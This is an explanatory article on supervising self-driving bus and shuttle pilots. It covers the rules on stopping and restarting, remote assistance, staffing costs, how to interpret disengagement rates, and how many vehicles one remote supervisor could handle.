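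ComfortDelGro's operators train for three weeks in Guangzhou, China. They also enforce rules that the software cannot. One operator, Seng, had to deal with a family who wanted to take a small child on board without a booster seat. Singapore currently requires a safety operator in the vehicle, but Grab is preparing for that to change. Sarah Ahmad, who supervises Grab's operators, has already qualified to manage several vehicles from an operations centre.

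| Place | Who is on board | Who helps from outside | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stavanger | A helper who does not drive | Control centre that must approve lane changes and overtaking | Public |
| Tampere | No safety driver | Remote monitoring | Public |
| Tallinn Airport | No safety operator | One supervisor per shuttle | Maintenance staff |
| Zurich Airport | No safety driver | Former safety drivers | None for four weeks, then airport staff |
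| Atlanta | An attendant who can drive | Command centre | Public |
| Punggol | A safety operator who can drive | Control centre | Public |

The Stavanger entry describes the arrangement planned for driverless service. In the services listed in the table's first four rows, nobody sits ready to take the wheel, but someone still watches each service.

### What the law asks of a supervisor

Under European rules, a driverless vehicle must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when its automation can no longer handle the situation. This usually means pulling over or stopping. The resulting stopped state is called the minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare the rules on how a vehicle may leave this condition.

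The EU regulation allows a fully automated vehicle to move again after a stop only once its self-checks, an operator on board or a remote operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1, published in 2024, is stricter. It always requires a human to be involved in the restart, so self-checks alone are not enough.

German law gives the task to a *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. When a vehicle has stopped, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor checks and approves it or picks another from several options. If the vehicle requests an alternative, the supervisor suggests one, which the software can still reject. According to *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025), German law still prohibited driving a vehicle remotely. A supervisor could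 therefore advise and authorise but not steer. Kröger and Brettin write that in Switzerland only a driver at the scene may move a stopped vehicle that cannot move by itself.

Norway regulates its pilots through a law on testing. Anyone who wants to test a self-driving vehicle, even on a closed or private site, has to apply to the roads administration (Statens vegvesen), according to its guide for applicants, *Veiledning til søker*. Procedures are specific to each project, so a supervisor's duties seem to depend largely on the individual permit. In Kongsberg, for example, the authority wanted someone able to reach the shuttle within five minutes.

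Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for the driving. A licensed company then has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, whereas the German approach describes what an individual has to do. The British Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations. Passengers in either country need someone who will notice that the bus has stopped and can do something about it.

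### Stopping safely, getting advice and starting again

Replacing the on-board operator requires a bus that can stop safely by itself, someone elsewhere who can help decide what it should do, and a way to get it moving again.

Stopping is the easiest, but a stopped vehicle is not always safe. Kröger and Brettin define the minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk in the circumstances, but that risk can still be too high. They collected nearly 30 reasons why a vehicle might have to stop, such as a power failure, flash ice or the behaviour of its occupants. For five of these, small groups of experts used yes-or-no questions to work through what could happen next. In most cases the vehicle could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of its design or the traffic rules.

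The study is about private cars and reports no measurements, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Most of its argument still applies to buses, and some problems are worse for them because a bus is harder to fit onto the side of the road and may carry dozens of people, some of them standing.

Suppose an e-ATAK loses one of its main sensors halfway through an 800-metre tunnel. It stops in its lane, because there is nowhere else to go, while other vehicles approach from behind. An alert appears in the control centre, and the supervisor has to find out what has failed, but most of the information comes from the vehicle's own sensors. Kröger and Brettin regard this dependence as one of the main limits of remote help.

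The supervisor can leave the bus where it is, return it to normal driving or have it creep out of the tunnel. Creeping 400 metres at 5 km/h takes nearly five minutes, during which the connection might drop and leave the bus in a worse place. Drivers who have started to overtake the stationary bus might also not expect it to move. The supervisor has to choose one of these options even if all of them are too dangerous.

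To avoid that choice, Kröger and Brettin propose that a vehicle should not drive automatically on any stretch where it could not stop at an acceptable risk, even if it can handle the driving there. For a bus route, this would mean checking what would happen if the bus broke down on each section. Stavanger's permit covers only selected sections, which could reflect such a check, but the reasons for the selection are not public. The Gothenburg collision suggests that the check should also consider traffic behind the bus, because a stop that protects the bus from an oncoming vehicle can expose it to a tram.

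Wolf and colleagues distinguish remote assistance, in which a person approves a manoeuvre or identifies an unknown object and the vehicle does the driving, from remote driving, in which the person controls steering and speed directly. A person can also stop the vehicle remotely or release it to continue. A short video delay is acceptable during assistance because the vehicle still reacts to its surroundings, but not during remote driving. At 40 km/h, a bus travels more than five metres during a half-second delay.

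They also separate two jobs in the control centre. A fleet manager watches all the vehicles and passes problems on to a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. The jobs are separate because someone working out why one bus has stopped cannot keep track of the others. In small fleets, one person could in theory do both. Remote operators face the same vigilance problem as operators on board, and they have not seen what happened just before the bus stopped.

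Wolf and colleagues recorded what safety drivers did at two sites but did not simply transfer those duties to the control room. They assume that a Level 4 vehicle always reaches a suitable stopped state, and they expect it to handle tasks such as clearing junctions and crossings by itself and to request help only in exceptional cases. Stavanger's bus does not fully meet that expectation, because it still needs approval to overtake a stopped vehicle, which is an everyday event on a bus route.

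When neither the software nor the supervisor can restart the vehicle, someone has to go to it. Wolf and colleagues call this person a field operator, as Kongsberg did. The helper on the Stavanger bus can calm passengers and help them get off, but the reports on the approval do not specify who would drive the bus away or how quickly they would arrive. A stranded vehicle is a nuisance on a short route through an industrial park, but on a main road it can block traffic and other buses, so the permit should specify the response time.

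### Whether removing the driver saves money

Drivers' wages are a large part of the cost of running a bus, and the main commercial reason for automation is the hope of saving them. So far, the services of 2026 have mostly moved the driver's work to other people. Tallinn Airport has one remote supervisor per shuttle. Stavanger plans to have a helper on board and staff in a control centre. In Punggol, one ComfortDelGro manager oversees five vehicles and 12 safety operators. Ordinary bus companies also employ more than one driver per bus to cover shifts, but their drivers can overtake without approval from a control room.

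The staff needed per running bus are the people on board plus the bus's share of a remote supervisor and a field operator. An ordinary bus needs one person. With a helper on board and one supervisor for five buses, an automated bus needs 1.2, even without field staff. With nobody on board, one supervisor for five buses and one field operator for ten, it needs 0.3. If the driver accounts for half the cost of an ordinary bus and the new staff earn about the same, reducing staff to 0.3 per bus saves 35 per cent of the total cost. The company must pay for the sensors, software, data connection and maintenance out of that saving.

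The number of buses one supervisor can handle depends on how often the buses need help. If each of five buses sends six requests an hour and each request takes a minute, the supervisor is busy about half the time. If the requests come at random, more than a third arrive while the supervisor is dealing with another bus, and passengers have to wait. With one request per bus per hour, only about 7 per cent do. An operating company therefore benefits more from reducing requests than from a slightly higher autonomy rate.

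Developers and operators have two replies. The first is that one person will soon supervise many vehicles. Olav Madland, the head of Applied Autonomy, told Rzeczpospolita that his company's technology already allows this and that managing a fleet instead of driving buses can lower costs considerably. His company sells the system, and none of the services described here has yet demonstrated such a saving. Kongsberg's participants had said their shuttle cost several times as much as a conventional bus, although the e-ATAK carries far more people and would spread its costs over more passengers.

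The second reply is that there won't be enough drivers. Nygård expects a shortage in Norway and sees a chance to offer public transport in places that are hard to serve today. Zurich Airport also gives staff shortages as a reason for its project. This argument can hold even if automation saves no money, because a region that cannot find drivers may have to choose between an expensive automated bus and no bus.

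The case for self-driving buses as an answer to the driver shortage is less convincing as long as each vehicle needs its own supervisor. Kröger and Brettin note that under the regulations, remote operators need further training and a suitable driving licence, so transport companies would partly be recruiting from the same people who could drive buses. A control centre could still attract some people who do not want to drive a bus, such as experienced drivers who can no longer sit at the wheel all day. A helper on board needs no bus licence if the job involves no driving. That makes the post easier to fill, but the company still has to pay someone to ride on every bus.

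## What the number of interventions does and does not measure

Several pilots have published figures on how often their vehicles needed help, but they counted different events and used different units.

### The rates in common units

The hourly rates that Schrank and colleagues observed equal one intervention about every nine minutes in HafenCity, every two minutes in Bergedorf and every three minutes in Lauenburg. In Ski, where the service began in April 2021 (Ruter, *Pilot projects in Ski*), the average was 4.5 switches to manual driving per 3.5-kilometre round, or 1.3 per kilometre.

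The table also includes a research van from Munich, which is not a shuttle but has unusually well-documented takeovers. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Volkswagen Multivan that used the open-source driving software Autoware on a route of up to 9.9 kilometres, which included city streets, rural roads and a highway. Over four days in September 2025, the van drove 236 kilometres in automated mode, and people took control 30 times.

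| Place and roads | Vehicle and year | What the count contains | Per hour | Per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HafenCity, new urban district | IAV shuttle, by 2021 | Observed interventions, including clearances | 6.4 | – |
| Bergedorf, narrow residential streets | EasyMile EZ10, by 2021 | Observed interventions, including clearances | 30 | – |
| Lauenburg, steep old town | Navya shuttle, by 2021 | Observed interventions, including clearances | 22.7 | About 3.7 |
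| Ski, residential roads | Converted Toyota van, from 2021 | Switches to manual driving | – | 1.3 |
| Kongsberg Technology Park, closed site | EasyMile EZ10, 2021 | Logged interventions with an operator on board | About 2 | 0.29 |
| Charlotte, campus roads | Navya shuttle, 2023 | Logged disengagements on the route | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Oxfordshire, business park | Minibus with Fusion software, 2023 | Operators' estimates of their takeovers | 10 to 20 | – |
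| Munich, city streets to highway | Volkswagen research van, 2025 | Unplanned takeovers | 4.8 | 0.13 |

A dash means the rate cannot be converted without an average speed, which the published counts do not include. The Charlotte figures are ranges because the number of trips is uncertain.

Only the three Hamburg-area rows share a method, because the same research group rode along in all three places. Their counts include clearances, while those from Ski and Charlotte include only changes to manual driving, so the two sets are not comparable. Charlotte's rate is probably too low, because the log seems to omit many takeovers. The Oxfordshire figures come from operators' memories and leave out places where manual driving was always necessary. Kongsberg's shuttle ran on a closed site, so its rate cannot be compared with rates from public streets.

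The comparison also depends on whether interventions are counted per kilometre or per hour. The Munich van and the Charlotte shuttle had about the same number of interventions per kilometre. But the van averaged 37 km/h, about four times the shuttle's speed, so its driver had to take over about four times as often per hour. Lauenburg's rate per kilometre is nearly three times that of Ski. But if the Ski vans averaged 15 km/h, their operators switched to manual about 19 times an hour, not far below Lauenburg's 23 interventions an hour.

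A common definition would make the figures more comparable, but not fully. California's mandatory reports use a single legal definition, yet Seegert and colleagues note that published analyses of them find rates from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile. Some of that 15,000-fold range must reflect real differences between vehicles and roads, but critics also blame inconsistent reporting and ambiguity in the legal definition.

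### Four reasons to take over

The counts combine interventions with very different causes. Most of them fit into four groups:

- The vehicle cannot do it. The HafenCity shuttles could follow only a predefined path in automated mode, so the operator had to drive them round a wrongly parked car.
- The vehicle may not do it. The Munich route began and ended on a private driveway where the rules did not allow automated driving, so a person drove there.
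- The vehicle would do it too cautiously. In Charlotte, operators drove through junctions by hand so that the shuttle would not stop at a green light.
- The vehicle might do it dangerously. The Munich van lost track of a bus directly ahead and started to accelerate towards it, so the safety driver took over.

Only the danger of a wrong manoeuvre concerns safety directly. In the other cases, a shuttle without help would stand still, drive more slowly or avoid the place altogether, and if this happened often, the service could not keep to a timetable. An operator who drives round a parked van, for example, is usually preventing a delay rather than an accident. These cases can still affect safety, because a shuttle that stops hard can injure passengers and one that stands in a junction can be hit.

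In eight of the 30 Munich takeovers, the van had stopped safely but could not continue, mostly because vehicles were parked in its lane. Three takeovers prevented it from breaking traffic rules when there was no immediate danger, and six were unnecessary. At most 13 therefore involved a possible hazard, and the van might have recovered by itself in some of those. In the three rule-violation cases, the software had read a red light as green or off. The same error could cause a collision at a busier moment, so the classification also depends on who is nearby.

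Rules can also slow a service without causing interventions. Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha (2025), in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, explain that the Charlotte shuttle made only right turns at intersections to comply with federal guidelines. At one junction, instead of turning left, it turned right into a car park and then right again onto the main road. Disengagement counts do not include the time this detour added to every full lap.

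The same study estimates how much disengagements slowed the shuttle by comparing stretches between official stops with and without a disengagement, allowing for road layout, weather, time of day and the number of other stops. A disengagement lowered the logarithm of the expected speed on a stretch by 0.803, which is a 55 per cent drop in speed. An average stretch was about 500 metres long, which takes three minutes at the shuttle's usual 6 mph and seven minutes at 45 per cent of that speed. One disengagement would therefore add nearly four minutes to a lap of about 22 minutes.

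Operators would not necessarily have saved four minutes by leaving the automation on. Heavy traffic can both slow the shuttle and prompt a takeover, and the model does not include the traffic at that moment. It also compares stretches with and without a disengagement, but the operator had to choose between driving by hand and waiting behind an obstacle, and waiting could have taken much longer.

### What distorts the count

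Proactive overrides can make the software look worse than it is. In five of the six unnecessary takeovers in Munich, the safety driver was worried about an object ahead, and in the other about stopping at a traffic light. The recordings later showed that the van was driving safely and legally. In a simple tally, all six would have been counted as software failures, and readers cannot subtract such cases when a shuttle pilot publishes only a total.

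People start most disengagements in California too. U.S. DOT reports that their share averaged 86 per cent in the reports for 2022 and 2023, and that some drivers took over as a precaution. Testers gave distinct descriptions in only 4 per cent of the reports. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier analysis in which test drivers started 80 per cent of disengagements, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or they did not trust the vehicle enough.

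Experience also changes the count, but not always in the same direction. Suppose a lap has ten awkward places, and the automation would make a dangerous mistake at two of them. A new operator takes over at five places, including those two. An experienced operator knows where the mistakes happen and takes over only there. A third operator, who has come to trust the shuttle too much, takes over at only one of the two places and lets the other mistake happen. The third lap has the fewest interventions and is the most dangerous, although the software is the same on all three.

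Evidence from test cars is also ambiguous. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* summarises California reports from 2014 to 2019. Disengagements started by the system became rarer as companies gained experience, while manual ones increased slightly. DEKRA suggests that drivers may have lost confidence in the technology or learned its limits better. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the opposite effect, in which disengagement rates fall because drivers trust the vehicle more, even though the system has not changed. In Oxfordshire, the bus improved during the same months that operators came to trust it more, so the two causes are hard to separate.

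The route also has a large effect on the number of interventions. TØI reports that the Norwegian pilots ran in low-speed settings such as a seafront promenade, a pedestrian zone and a residential area. This is a sensible way to begin, but a low intervention rate there does not predict the rate on an ordinary bus line. The Munich van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7 per cent) without a disengagement. With about 12 lights per ride, that still meant a takeover at a light every six or seven rides. A route with twice as many similar lights would have twice as many of these takeovers.

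Researchers also decide which data to leave out. Golchin and colleagues removed days on which the Charlotte service did not run, to describe typical operation. Seegert and colleagues left out two rides on which the van's lidar-based object detection was not working, as well as planned exits from automated mode and faults before a ride began. These choices are reasonable for a study of driving software, but passengers are also affected by the days when the shuttle does not run.

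Some studies of speed or comfort exclude manual driving to measure only the automation. Their results describe only the parts of the route that the shuttle could drive by itself. If a lap consists of 20 minutes of automated driving and five minutes in which the operator drives or restarts the system, the study covers only the 20 minutes, but the timetable has to allow for 25.

### What a replay could add

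*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that many disengagements are near misses, from which engineers can learn how far a system is from its safety target and which flaws to fix. But it rejects the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety, because safety during testing also depends on how quickly and correctly the driver reacts. The rate can fall because the software has improved or because the driver has become less attentive.

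Telling these apart requires working out what would have happened without the override. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo does this by simulation. The simulation starts from the recorded movements of the vehicle and everyone around it until the operator took over, then predicts how the software would have driven for the next few seconds. Waymo checks the result for collisions and near misses, and uses problem cases to develop and test changes to the software.

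*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that in simulations by Google and Waymo, about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. This proportion does not apply to shuttles, because it comes from faster vehicles and from disengagements that the companies had to report, which exclude routine actions such as clearances. At Bergedorf's 30 interventions an hour, it would mean that operators prevented six collisions an hour, although observers there rated the average event as not very critical.

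Simulation works less well for very early overrides. An operator in Ski took over at 15 km/h when the van was 50 metres, or 12 seconds, from a pedestrian. A simulation of a few seconds would end before the van reached the pedestrian, and a longer one would depend increasingly on guesses about what the pedestrian would do. The pedestrian might also have behaved differently if the van had not slowed down.

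A replay also needs the vehicle's software and detailed data, which manufacturers may refuse to share. The manufacturer in Detroit, for example, refused to share its operating data. Written reports are a poor substitute for such data. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) found that most of California's reports gave too little detail to reconstruct the scene, so they had to take their example scenarios from other publications.

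Reviewing the recordings, as the Munich team did, is a cheaper option. An expert examined the sensor data and software messages from before each takeover, identified the cause and judged how critical it was. The judgement was partly subjective, and the expert did not have the driver's account. Seegert and colleagues suggest adding short notes at the moment of takeover or a structured interview afterwards. In a shuttle, the operator could record which of the four reasons applied, and someone else could check a sample against the video. This would not settle every doubtful case, but it would distinguish takeovers caused by an overgrown hedge from those caused by the shuttle failing to detect a cyclist.

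### How many vehicles one person could supervise

The share of time spent on interventions sets an upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. If interventions take up a share *s* of each vehicle's time, *N* vehicles need *N* × *s* of the supervisor's time. This cannot exceed 1, which is all of the supervisor's time, so *N* cannot exceed 1/*s*.

If *s* is the manual share of the whole ride in the three Hamburg-area pilots, one supervisor could handle at most about 6 vehicles in HafenCity, 16 in Bergedorf and 8 in Lauenburg. Reaching these limits would require a supervisor who understands every situation instantly, works without a break and never gets two calls at once.

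The time a supervisor needs to understand the situation has the largest effect where interventions are short and frequent. If the supervisor needs 20 extra seconds each time to look at the cameras and find out what is wrong, the share of each hour spent on interventions grows by the number of interventions per hour multiplied by 20/3,600.

| | HafenCity | Bergedorf | Lauenburg |
|---|---|---|---|
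| Manual share of the ride | 17.78% | 6.37% | 12.37% |
| Limit from manual time alone | 5.6 | 15.7 | 8.1 |
| Interventions per hour | 6.43 | 30.00 | 22.74 |
| Share with 20 extra seconds per intervention | 21.4% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Limit with 20 extra seconds | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Bergedorf's operators drove manually for the smallest share of the time, but this apparent advantage almost disappears under remote supervision, because a supervisor would have to take in a new situation 30 times an hour for each vehicle. The 20 seconds are only an assumption, and the limit would be higher if operators could give many of the clearances at a glance.

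Even four vehicles would be too many in practice, because the supervisor would have almost no free time and calls would overlap. If Bergedorf's calls came at random and a supervisor had two shuttles, nearly a quarter of new calls would come while the supervisor was busy with the other shuttle. With four shuttles, more than half would have to wait.

The on-board figures are also an imperfect guide to remote supervision. Some interventions would disappear, because operators on board often take over just to spare passengers a jolt, and a remote supervisor would have little reason to do that. Others would take longer, as they did in Kongsberg when a field operator had to walk to the shuttle.

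A remote supervisor also cannot help with every kind of problem. Brecht and colleagues examined the causes of 2,629 disengagements in California from December 2020 to November 2021. About 79 per cent fell into categories that they consider remotely solvable in principle, such as faulty object detection or path planning. These categories exclude general software failures and failures of the actuators, which move the steering and brakes. In Munich, a remote operator was available on every ride and resolved five of the 30 disengagements, in all of which the van was stuck.

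The limit of 1/*s* applies only to interventions that can wait, such as helping a vehicle that is stuck. A vehicle that accelerates towards a bus cannot wait for help, so it has to avoid dangerous mistakes like this by itself, however few vehicles the supervisor has.
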